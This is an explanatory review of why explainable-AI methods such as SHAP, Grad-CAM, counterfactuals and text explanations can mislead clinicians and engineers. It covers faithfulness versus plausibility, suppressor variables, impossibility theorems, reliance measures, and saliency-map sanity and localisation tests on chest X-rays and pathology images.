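# Failures of explainable AI in medicine and industry: why explanations confuse rather than clarify users

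## What AI explanations are and how they can fail a user

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods that attach a human-readable reason to an AI model's output. The demand for such reasons comes from how modern models are built. A neural network that classifies medical images often contains millions of numerical settings that nobody can read as a line of argument, so its users see little beyond its inputs and outputs. Engineers call such a model a black box. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026) traces the field in its present form to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US military, began a programme to find methods that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

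A model that analyses chest X-rays may give a doctor an estimate that the patient probably has pneumonia, together with a coloured overlay on the image. Michigan Engineering published one such picture with news of an experiment on clinicians, which a later section describes. In the picture, a yellow cloud covers the left lung and fades through green to blue, with yellow marking the areas the model used most in making its estimate. The overlay shows where the influential pixels are, but it doesn't show what mattered there, which could be fluid, a rib, a tube or the brightness of the film. It also doesn't show whether the patient has pneumonia, so a doctor who takes it for a second opinion in favour of that diagnosis is misreading it.

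### The forms an explanation can take

Most explanations in use are post-hoc: a separate computation produces them after the fact for a model that people cannot read directly. The main forms, with the one alternative to post-hoc explanation at the end, are these:

- Feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to one prediction. For a patient with a high predicted risk of sepsis it might read: lactate +0.20, heart rate +0.08, age −0.03. SHAP, a widely used method of this kind, shares out the difference between this patient's prediction and the average one, by a formula that the next section explains.
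- A heatmap, or saliency map, does the same for an image by colouring the regions that most influenced the prediction, as on the X-ray above. Grad-CAM is a common method for making one.
- Similar cases justify a prediction by resemblance: this foetus is at 30 weeks because it looks like a 30-week foetus among the training images.
- A counterfactual explanation states what would have to change in the input for the prediction to change. With a smaller and smoother lesion, the model would have classed this mammogram as low-risk.
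- A text explanation gives the reason in ordinary language, now usually from a large language model: "The opacity in the lower left lobe and the patient's fever suggest pneumonia."
- An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because it is simple enough to follow. An example is a decision tree of five yes-or-no questions that a nurse can trace with a finger.

Feature attribution, which ranks or highlights a model's inputs, dominates research on how users respond to AI explanations, at least in medicine. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková et al., 2025) covers 82 studies in which people judged or worked with explanations from a real model. Of these, 58 used feature attribution. SHAP was the most common single method, with 17 studies, followed by Grad-CAM with seven. The search dates from May 2024, so these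 counts poorly reflect the text explanations that have spread since.

### Who wants an explanation, and what for

Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) ask in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* what an explanation must enable a clinician, a patient or an organisation to understand and do. The answer is quite different for each.

Developers want to find faults in a model. Models that detect a collapsed lung on X-rays have turned out to rely on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition, and a developer who sees a heatmap centred on the drain can infer that something is wrong with the training data. The developer can look at hundreds of these maps and doesn't need to reach a conclusion about any one patient.

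Clinicians, fraud analysts and machine operators have to decide on one case, often within minutes, and want to know whether to follow the model this time. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed 82 healthcare studies, 50 of which involved this kind of decision. Only three were about improving a model, and one was about auditing.

A person subject to an automated decision may want to contest it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a case in which a customer had sought information from the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, it may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result,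 which is in effect a counterfactual explanation.

Regulators want evidence that a company's system is fit to use, and companies want to satisfy them. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret their output. Aktas, Durak and colleagues note in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) that the EU has postponed this duty to August 2028 for AI inside medical devices. The Act's individual right to an explanation does not cover those devices.

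An explanation that serves one audience may be useless to another. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) point out that an accurate account of how a model works may help a developer debug it but give a decision maker little help in judging a single recommendation. As Afroogh and colleagues observe, researchers have not settled which of these audiences the field is for, and that makes many of its successes and failures hard to compare.

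### What has to go right

An explanation works for someone deciding on a case only if three conditions are met, according to *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at the insurer AXA and several French institutions. The model has to make an accurate prediction. The explainer, the method that generates the explanation, has to give a faithful account that meets the user's needs. The user has to understand that account and use it properly. If any condition isn't met, the researchers call the result an explanation failure.

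Requiring the model to be accurate seems too strict for the doctor with the X-ray, because every model sometimes errs, and those are the cases in which the doctor most needs help. It is enough that either the model is right or the user can see that it is wrong. Fok and Weld base their account on this possibility. In their example, a model reports that a path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit and highlights the path. Solving the maze takes a long time, but anyone can follow the highlighted path in seconds and see whether it runs through a wall. If it does, the user has caught the error, though another path may still exist. They conclude that for decisions the faithfulness of an explanation hardly matters, as long as it lets the user check the answer.

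That argument is convincing for mazes, but a heatmap over the left lung doesn't let a doctor check the answer in that way. To find out whether the patient has pneumonia, the doctor must still read the lung, much as they would without the heatmap. People who cannot check an answer tend to judge the reasoning instead, so it matters a great deal whether the reasoning they are shown is what the model actually used.

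In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew the distinction that most later work uses. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. If a model relied on the chest drain for its diagnosis, a heatmap centred on the drain is faithful but implausible, and the doctor will rightly distrust the diagnosis. A heatmap of the same model centred on the diseased tissue is plausible but unfaithful, which Aktas and colleagues consider more worrying because nobody can distinguish it by eye from a good explanation.

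The problem is acute for text explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours explanations that sound right over those that report what the model computed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes checking whether an explanation is faithful to that computation as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly. They use indirect tests instead, and the conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

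Some critics think the trouble lies in post-hoc explanation as such. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the model, and that every post-hoc explanation must therefore leave something out. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that people rely on human experts even though experts' stated reasons often do not match how they reached their judgements. An approximate account can still teach a doctor how the output would shift if the input changed. This seems right, but the approximation may be close for one patient and poor for the next, and the doctor usually cannot tell which from the explanation itself.

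### Failures of the system and failures of the reader

Bove and colleagues sort the things that go wrong into failures of the system and failures that arise from the user's inferences.

On the system side, an explanation is misleading when the explainer is unfaithful to the model or when the model itself is wrong, as when it lists reasons for a pneumonia that the patient does not have. Explanations can also be contradictory, even if each is faithful to an accurate model. Parts of one explanation may compete. For example, a risk score may treat a patient's age as raising their risk and their years since retirement as lowering it, though a reader sees the two as much the same thing. Explanations may be unstable, so that two nearly identical patients with the same prediction get different reasons. Methods that involve random sampling can even give different reasons for the same patient on a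 second run. Two methods may also be incompatible, as when one heatmap marks a mass in the lung and another marks the edge of the image. Aktas and colleagues warn against the natural response of picking the map that fits one's own impression.

Bove and colleagues describe failures that can arise on the user's side even when the model is accurate and the explanation is faithful. A mismatch occurs when the explanation's form is not what the user wanted. In a design workshop for a diagnostic tool, many doctors said they would rather see alternative hypotheses than the tool's scores for individual inputs. An explanation is counterintuitive when its content conflicts with what an expert already knows. Insurance fraud experts, for instance, may doubt a correct prediction because the reasons look odd to them. Biased inferences come from general habits of thought. People tend to trust a system more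 once it offers any explanation, regardless of quality, and they find longer explanations more plausible than shorter ones.

Bove and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two sides is not sharp. Unstable explanations may look like a defect in the explainer when the model really does behave differently for two patients the doctor considers alike. What counts as a failure also depends on what the user was trying to do. A counterintuitive explanation, for example, is sometimes the most valuable kind, because the expert's surprise exposes a fault in the model.

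### How researchers measure whether an explanation helped

Many studies ask people how far they trust a system or how well they understand it, but the answers are hard to interpret. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings rated their trust at an average of 8.8 for the AI with explanations, 7.3 for the AI without them and 8.4 for their own manual scoring. Yet one participant performed poorly, and the study concluded that this person's trust was misplaced. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, ten clinicians estimated the age of foetuses from ultrasound images. Explanations slightly raised their confidence in their own estimates but did not significantly change their trust in the model, their reliance on it or their accuracy.

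A stricter test of understanding is whether users can predict the model's output on a new or altered input. This identifies people who only think they understand. But a doctor could learn to predict perfectly that the model will report a collapsed lung whenever an image shows a chest drain, and this would not help the doctor diagnose a patient without one.

For decisions, the most informative measures are of behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with a model's advice. People rely on a model appropriately when they follow its right advice and overrule its wrong advice. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance.

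These measures can diverge, as in the following example with invented numbers. A doctor makes 100 yes-or-no diagnoses with a model that is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. The doctor first works without explanations, then with them on a comparable set of cases.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Right advice followed | 72 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
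| Wrong advice followed | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Agreement with the model | 78 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 86 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Explanations increase both the doctor's trust in the model and agreement with its advice. The doctor gains two correct decisions by accepting more good advice but loses eight by accepting more bad advice, and now does no better than the model alone. The explanations would have seemed successful in a study that reported only the first row, or only agreement.

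Accuracy alone can also mislead. If the model had been right in 98 cases out of 100, and the doctor had followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the table, correct decisions would have risen from about 90 to about 91, even though the doctor had become just as gullible. An experiment's result therefore depends partly on how many errors its designers included, so readers need separate figures for right and wrong advice.

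In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), text explanations raised appropriate reliance overall, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper cautions against reading the overall gain as a better ability to tell good advice from bad.

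Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed go a step further and have people answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Without that first answer, a researcher cannot distinguish a doctor who followed the model from one who would have said the same thing anyway. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out two measures for cases in which the person and the model at first disagree:

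- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person stays put.

Suppose that, in each column of the table, the doctor's first answer was right in 15 of the 20 cases with wrong advice. Without explanations, the doctor abandoned one of those right answers, so relative self-reliance was 14/15, or 0.93. With explanations, the doctor abandoned nine, and it fell to 6/15, or 0.40. Neither measure includes the other five cases, in which the doctor and the model made the same mistake from the start, though a good explanation might have alerted the doctor in those cases too.

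## What the calculations behind explanations can and cannot show

The meaning of an attribution such as "lactate +0.20" depends on the question behind the calculation. SHAP compares one patient with an average patient. A doctor who sees the number probably has a different question, such as whether the lactate level points to sepsis or what would happen if it fell. The answers can differ widely even when the software makes no error.

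### How SHAP shares out a prediction

SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint venture among its members. The inputs take the place of the members, and the model's output takes the place of the gains. SHAP starts from a baseline, a reference case such as an average patient, and switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to the patient's own. It credits each input with the resulting change in the output. Because that change can depend on which inputs have already switched, SHAP averages each input's credit over every possible order.

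In symbols, the Shapley value of input i in a model with n inputs is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the patient's values and all others have baseline values. The difference on the right is therefore the change in output when i switches from its baseline value to the patient's value after the inputs in S have switched. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

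For example, an alarm could multiply two inputs, f = x₁ × x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the patient has a fever, x₂ is 1 if the patient has a high white-cell count, and each is 0 otherwise. The patient has both signs and the baseline has neither. If fever changes from its baseline value to the patient's value first, the output stays at 0. Changing the white-cell count then raises the output to 1, so the white-cell count gets all the credit. In the opposite order, fever gets all the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets a credit of 0.5.

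Two simpler methods give different scores. Changing one input at a time from the baseline gives each sign a score of 0, because neither sets off the alarm by itself. Changing one at a time from the patient's actual state gives each a score of 1, because removing either would silence the alarm. Fever's contribution to the same prediction is therefore 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on the method, and none of these is a mistake. The 0.5 divides the credit between the signs so that their scores add up to the whole output. A doctor would be wrong to conclude from the 0.5 that bringing down the fever would halve the output, since the output would fall to 0.

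Two explanations can each add up to the model's full output and still disagree. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a model that cubes the sum of its two inputs, with inputs of 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero. The output is 216, which Shapley's rule divides into 170 and 46. Integrated gradients, a method that accumulates the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the case, divides it into 180 and 36. The paper proves that each method is the only one that satisfies a certain list of reasonable conditions. The lists differ slightly, and there is no mathematical way to determine which is right for a doctor.

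### A sensor that carries no information about the fault

A harder problem arises when inputs share noise. Suppose sensor A on a machine measures a fault signal plus temperature drift, and sensor B measures only the drift. The best model is A − B, because the subtraction cancels the drift. When the fault signal is 2 and the drift is 3, A reads 5, B reads 3 and the model correctly outputs 2. With both baselines at zero, the Shapley values are +5 for A and −3 for B. But B alone gives no information about the fault, since it would also read 3 on a healthy machine at the same temperature.

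Statisticians call B a suppressor variable: it has no relation to the target but improves the prediction by removing noise from another input. Stefan Haufe of the Technische Universität Berlin and colleagues showed in 2014 how such variables mislead people who interpret the weights of linear models. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) then derived how popular explanation methods handle a two-input problem of this type. SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME (which fits a simple model around one case) all give the suppressor a non-zero score. A user following a counterfactual explanation would also change the suppressor. Looking only at the highest scores does not solve the problem, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative input's.

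An engineer who takes B's contribution of −3 as evidence would conclude that a high reading on B counts against a fault. A colleague who knows that B only tracks temperature might reject the model, even though it is exactly right. If someone removes B as irrelevant, the output rises from 2 to 5 and may set off a false alarm. Cooling the machine would not change the output, since both readings would fall by the same amount.

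*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from medicine, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model corrects for age. If the normal level rises with age, the explanation gives an older patient's age a negative score, which a doctor could easily take to mean that age protects against the disease. The same ambiguity affects audits for discrimination. A hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be discriminating, or it may be using sex to remove an irrelevant difference from another input, and an auditor can't tell which from the attribution alone.

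This failure occurs even though the explanation is faithful. The model does subtract B, so the score for B would pass a common test of faithfulness, which removes an input and checks whether predictions get worse. Choosing an interpretable model doesn't help much either. A − B is about as readable as a model can be, but the engineer still doesn't know how the data arose.

Some methods do give B a score of zero. Haufe and colleagues proposed one in 2014 that measures how much each input varies with the model's output across the data, and newer versions extend it to non-linear models. It suits an engineer who wants to know which sensors carry information about the fault, but the zero for B would mislead an engineer deciding which sensors to keep.

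### Why a high score does not identify a cause

An attribution is calculated from the model's formula and a chosen baseline, so it cannot by itself show what caused a patient's disease. Afroogh and colleagues observe that "explanation" in XAI generally concerns "how a model works, not how the world works".

An input can get a high importance score because it causes the disease, because the disease causes it, because a third factor causes both, or because it is a suppressor. It can also be a trace of treatment, like the chest drain in X-rays of a collapsed lung. Removing the drain would lower the model's estimate but would not treat the lung. In a factory, vibration may predict bearing failure very well, but padding the sensor would lower the predicted risk without preventing the failure. Operators sometimes mistake importance for cause, as a later section describes.

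Counterfactual explanations are especially easy to misread in this way because they look like advice. Haufe and colleagues warn that a change that alters the model's prediction may not alter the actual outcome. They cite Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues, who showed that recommending effective changes generally requires complete knowledge of the causal structure behind the data. Observational records alone can't supply that knowledge, however accurate the model is.

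*cc-Shapley* (2026) therefore argues that any measure of importance needs a causal diagram alongside the data. For the two sensors, the diagram would have one arrow from the fault to A and another from temperature to A, which makes B's role obvious. B's role can't be read from the scores alone, because an input with a negative score isn't always a suppressor. In many hospital and factory problems nobody knows the full diagram, so a high score is at most a reason to run an experiment.

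### What happens if this input changes?

Under fairly mild conditions, an attribution does not settle even a more modest question that concerns only the model: would its output rise if this patient's lactate rose a little? Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024.

Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is just a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires two things of the setting:

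- The input can vary over a range around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of change that the user is asking about.
- The model family is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near this case with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose a user wants to know which of two effects a change to the input will have, such as raising or lowering the output. Under these conditions, no rule that uses only the attributions has a better guarantee than random guessing. Any such rule has one guaranteed success rate for models that show the first effect and another for models that show the second, and the two rates add up to at most 1, a total that a coin flip also achieves.

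An invented model that predicts the risk of sepsis from lactate alone shows why. It puts the risk at 0.3 for a baseline lactate of 1 and at 0.5 for the patient's lactate of 3, so a complete method must give lactate a score of +0.20. In one version of the model, risk rises steadily with lactate. In another, it climbs to 0.6 at a lactate of 2.5 and is falling by the time lactate reaches 3. A small further rise in lactate would raise the predicted risk in the first version and lower it in the second, but the explanation is the same for both. The proof extends this idea to any number of inputs by altering the model far from the patient until the scores match.

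So a positive score doesn't mean that increasing the input would increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry criteria didn't affect the survival results.

The theorem has exceptions. Most attribution methods work for linear models, and the plain gradient, meaning the slope of the output at the patient's values, is reliable for small enough changes to the inputs. The theorem also describes the worst case, so ordinary training might still produce models on which attributions work well. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five standard tables of data and three image collections and varied inputs by up to a tenth of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in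 almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

A direct alternative is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check ten inputs with no false alarms and detect over 90% of real effects, provided that the output never changes faster than the inputs. For many models this takes little computing, and it answers the user's question, though only about the model.

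Newer theory suggests that the difficulty lies more in complex models than in any particular method. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some way the model could treat other cases that the prediction alone left possible. They prove that SHAP is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree of unknown depth, because a deep enough tree can treat other patients in almost any way and still produce the same scores for this one. SHAP becomes informative if the tree's depth has a known limit, and gradients become informative if the model's slope can't change abruptly. A counterfactual is informative for a complex model only if it is certain to be the nearest case with a different result, which the programs that search for counterfactuals don't guarantee.

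This gives some support to Rudin's preference for simple models. Günther and colleagues also suggest that post-hoc explanations could be kept if users are told how stable the model is around the case. Their standard is strict because it covers every function the model could conceivably be. A developer who has tested a model for months knows much more about it than its type, but a patient or loan applicant usually does not.

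### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Gradients are also the raw material of Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017. Deep inside an image network is a stack of small grids that engineers call feature maps. Each map records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. In ResNet-50, a common network, the last stack holds 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. To explain a pneumonia score, Grad-CAM goes through these steps:

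1. It calculates how much the score would change if the value of each cell in each map rose slightly.
2. It averages these gradients over each map, which gives one weight per map.
3. It multiplies every map by its weight and adds the maps together, cell by cell.
4. It sets negative totals to zero, stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

The addition in step 3 hides why a cell is highlighted. Suppose one map responds to the edges of ribs and another to cloudy tissue. A rib strength of 4 times a weight of 0.5 gives a cell a total of 2, and so does a cloudiness of 1 times a weight of 2. The two cells have the same colour on the overlay, though only the cloudy one looks like pneumonia. Showing the separate maps wouldn't solve the problem, because they come without labels and somebody would have to guess which pattern each one detects.

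Setting negative totals to zero removes the regions that counted against pneumonia, so the doctor sees only the regions that supported the diagnosis. Their location is also approximate, because each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and its value depends on a still larger part of the image.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM's values don't add up to the prediction. That doesn't help doctors much, because Grad-CAM's gradients describe the effect of slight changes to a grid inside the network, and doctors' questions aren't about that grid.

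### Does stating the baseline solve the problem?

Defenders of Shapley values have a good reply to much of this. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) argues that an attribution explains why the model gave this output rather than the output for a stated reference. In the fever example, 0.5 each is correct when the reference is a patient with neither sign. If the reference is a patient with a fever but a normal white-cell count, fever gets 0 and the count gets 1, which is also correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes the same position. Dependence on the reference is a failure only if researchers don't state which one they used, or if they present one result as the definitive attribution.

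In the two-sensor example, a sensible engineer would use average readings as the baseline instead of zero. If the fault signal averages 0 and the drift averages 3, both baselines are 3, and the scores become +2 for A and 0 for B, as the engineer would hope. But if the machine warms up and the drift rises to 6 while the fault stays the same, A reads 8, B reads 6, and the scores are again +5 and −3. The −3 now means specifically that the drift is 3 above average and the model has subtracted the excess. An engineer who understands the model and the baseline can work this out, but a bar labelled "sensor B: −3" doesn't show it.

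Choosing a baseline is often difficult. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives an example in which changing the numerical code for a person's sex moves the score for sex from 0 to −10. This happens because the baseline sets every input to zero, and the meaning of zero is arbitrary. An average baseline avoids that problem. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tables of data rarely have a neutral reference point, and the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

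Users also need to know how the method fills in the inputs it treats as absent. Merrick and Taly describe a removal company's hiring model that recommends every man and ignores whether an applicant can lift. In their invented pool of applicants, all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, SHAP as originally defined gives sex and lifting 0.05 each, because it fills the gaps from applicants who resemble him. KernelSHAP, a widely used version that draws on all applicants, gives sex 0.10 and lifting 0. IME, which treats every combination of inputs as equally likely, gives sex 0.50 and lifting 0. Someone auditing the model with the original definition would conclude that lifting ability mattered as much as sex. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that when two inputs are perfectly correlated, filling gaps from similar cases and filling them from all cases can give values that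 differ by any factor. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled (Extended Version)* (2025) attributes SHAP's failures to how it assigns a value to each set of inputs rather than to Shapley's rule, and proposes a replacement.

Even a fully specified attribution describes only one trained model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when inputs are strongly correlated, no importance ranking can match the model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once. If income and debt ratio carry much the same information, equally good credit models may rely mainly on either, and a lender that retrains its model could give customers a different main reason for refusal. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging scores over 25 or more models makes the ranking stable, but the average describes the group of models,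 not the one that refused the loan.

The defenders are right that a well-posed question has a correct answer, but the question a method answers is usually not the one the user has. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) similarly concluded that the problem Shapley values solve does not match the uses people propose for them. A hospital should state the baseline under every chart, but even then its doctors might want to know something the chart doesn't show.

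### Why theory cannot say how often users are misled

A proof can establish that a misleading explanation is possible, and sometimes how common it would be under stated assumptions. For one simple family of curves, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong for between a quarter and a half of the models. That range depends on how they sampled the curves, which is not how hospital models are produced. Wilming and colleagues studied a linear problem with a perfect suppressor, but they expect real suppressors to have some relation to the target. Tests on real data, such as the injection moulding data in the next section, are needed to measure how often such inputs distort explanations in practice.

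Whether an explanation misleads also depends on who reads it. The engineer who installed the two sensors would probably recognise the −3 as a temperature correction, while a new operator might shut down the wrong part of the machine. A doctor might use "lactate +0.20" only as a reminder to look at the lactate result, and then it hardly matters that the score can't predict the effect of a change. Others may ignore the scores. Calculations on the model can't show how a given user will respond, so researchers have to watch users make decisions to learn how often they misread explanations and how much harm results.

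## Tests of explanation methods on medical and factory data

Researchers can test an explanation method without users if they know what a correct explanation would look like. To set up such a test, they can damage the model, plant a fault in the data, or use images on which specialists have outlined the disease. Methods often pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Heatmaps that barely change when the model is destroyed

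A heatmap is supposed to reflect what a network has learned, so erasing that learning should change the heatmap. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two checks on this idea that researchers still use.

In one check, researchers made a heatmap from a trained network, replaced the learned numbers in the layer nearest the output with random ones, and made the heatmap again. They repeated this with each layer below until nothing the network had learned was left. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

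The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both checks. Guided BackProp, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided BackProp's map by Grad-CAM's, did not change either. Integrated gradients fell in between. After several rounds of randomisation, its map still showed the shape of a bird, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was unrelated to the original.

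This is probably because some of these methods mostly trace edges. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no model and no training data, produced very similar pictures. The rim of the heart has a strong edge on an X-ray whether or not the network used it, so a map that highlights it could easily seem reasonable to a doctor.

A method that fails these checks can't help anyone find faults in a model. Passing proves much less, because a map of random noise that changed each time would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the layer-by-layer check to a new image model and takes the large changes in its maps as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. The check can only show that the maps depend on the model in some way.

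The results also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation test with pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. This time Guided BackProp passed, as plain gradients did. The original test may have underrated Guided BackProp because, when a picture shows a single object, tracing its edges produces much the same map as marking the evidence for its class.

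### Do heatmaps mark the disease?

Guided BackProp also passed on chest X-rays in a broader test by Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They trained networks to detect collapsed lungs in one public collection of X-rays and pneumonia in another, then compared heatmaps from eight methods with outlines or boxes marking the disease.

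The score treats each highlighted pixel in the heatmap as a prediction that disease is present there. It combines precision, the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, with recall, the share of the outlined area that the map highlights. A perfect map scores 1.

| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best heatmap method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
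| The same average map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients, the worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |

The comparison with the average map is the most damaging. The researchers made this map by averaging the outlines from other patients' X-rays, so it shows where the disease usually occurs and contains no information about the patient being examined. XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, was the only method that beat the average map on either collection. Grad-CAM was no better than the map for collapsed lungs and worse for pneumonia. Two other methods located pneumonia better when applied to a network with random settings than to the trained one.

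In the randomisation check by Arun and colleagues, a method passed if its map for a fully randomised network resembled its original map no more than two different patients' maps resemble each other. Five of the eight methods failed this check on the collapsed-lung images and two failed it on the pneumonia images, with XRAI failing on both. Every method failed at least one of the study's criteria.

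They also trained the same type of network twice and compared the two networks' saliency maps for each X-ray. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored only 0.18 for collapsed lungs. XRAI scored 0.64, and two copies of the network trained to outline the disease scored 0.98. Two accurate networks may rely on different evidence, so a low score isn't necessarily a defect in the explanation. XRAI may be consistent partly because it is insensitive to the model.

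Radiologists don't draw identical outlines either, so it helps to compare the heatmaps' scores with theirs. The 2022 study that introduced CheXlocalize, a set of chest X-rays with outlines of ten findings, made this comparison. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew their own for comparison. Grad-CAM was generally the best of seven heatmap methods, but its overlap with the reference was on average 24% lower than the three radiologists', and its brightest point fell inside the outline 29% less often.

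The gap was widest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% lower. It did worst on small findings and those with long or irregular shapes, as one would expect given the coarse grid behind its maps. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, however, its overlap was more than double the radiologists'. A heatmap can also mark the wrong place even when the prediction is accurate. The networks were very accurate at detecting whether an X-ray showed a support device such as a tube, but the brightest point of the heatmap lay on the device only 36% of the time.

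It is hard to tell from these scores whether the heatmap or the network is at fault, because a faithful heatmap of a network that relies on the chest drain would also score badly. Localisation tests measure plausibility more than faithfulness. Plausibility still matters because it is what a doctor sees, and a doctor who uses the heatmap to find a lesion needs it to mark the right place.

Grad-CAM has performed even worse on three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 maps from a standard network. Only 37 marked a slice that contained the lesion, and none marked the lesion's core.

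Explanation methods did better on microscope images of breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) compared them on three networks and 2,847 small image patches on which pathologists had marked the tumour. GradCAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM that weights each cell of the grid separately, came closest to the pathologists' markings. With the best network, its map and the marked tumour overlapped on 52% of the area they covered together. SHAP reached 46%.

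Costa da Silva also measured faithfulness by blanking out the highest-scoring pixels step by step and recording how far the predicted probability of cancer fell. SHAP came first, with an average fall of 0.61 against 0.57 for GradCAM++. SHAP therefore tracked the model best, although GradCAM++ had matched the pathologists best. The differences are modest, and GradCAM++'s lead on location is uncertain. The paper reports that this lead over SHAP was not statistically significant, yet gives confidence intervals for the two methods that are far apart.

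These location scores cover only cancerous patches that the network classified correctly. This is reasonable, since a wrong diagnosis has no correct region to compare with, but it leaves out the cases in which a pathologist most needs a warning. Costa da Silva also found that more accurate networks had maps closer to the pathologists' markings, and inferred that the networks had learned real signs of cancer. The comparison included only three networks, so it is weak evidence for that conclusion.

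### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspected

Heatmaps can be useful to developers even if they locate disease poorly. In one demonstration, LIME showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But researchers in such demonstrations often know what they are looking for, while a hospital's engineer may not.

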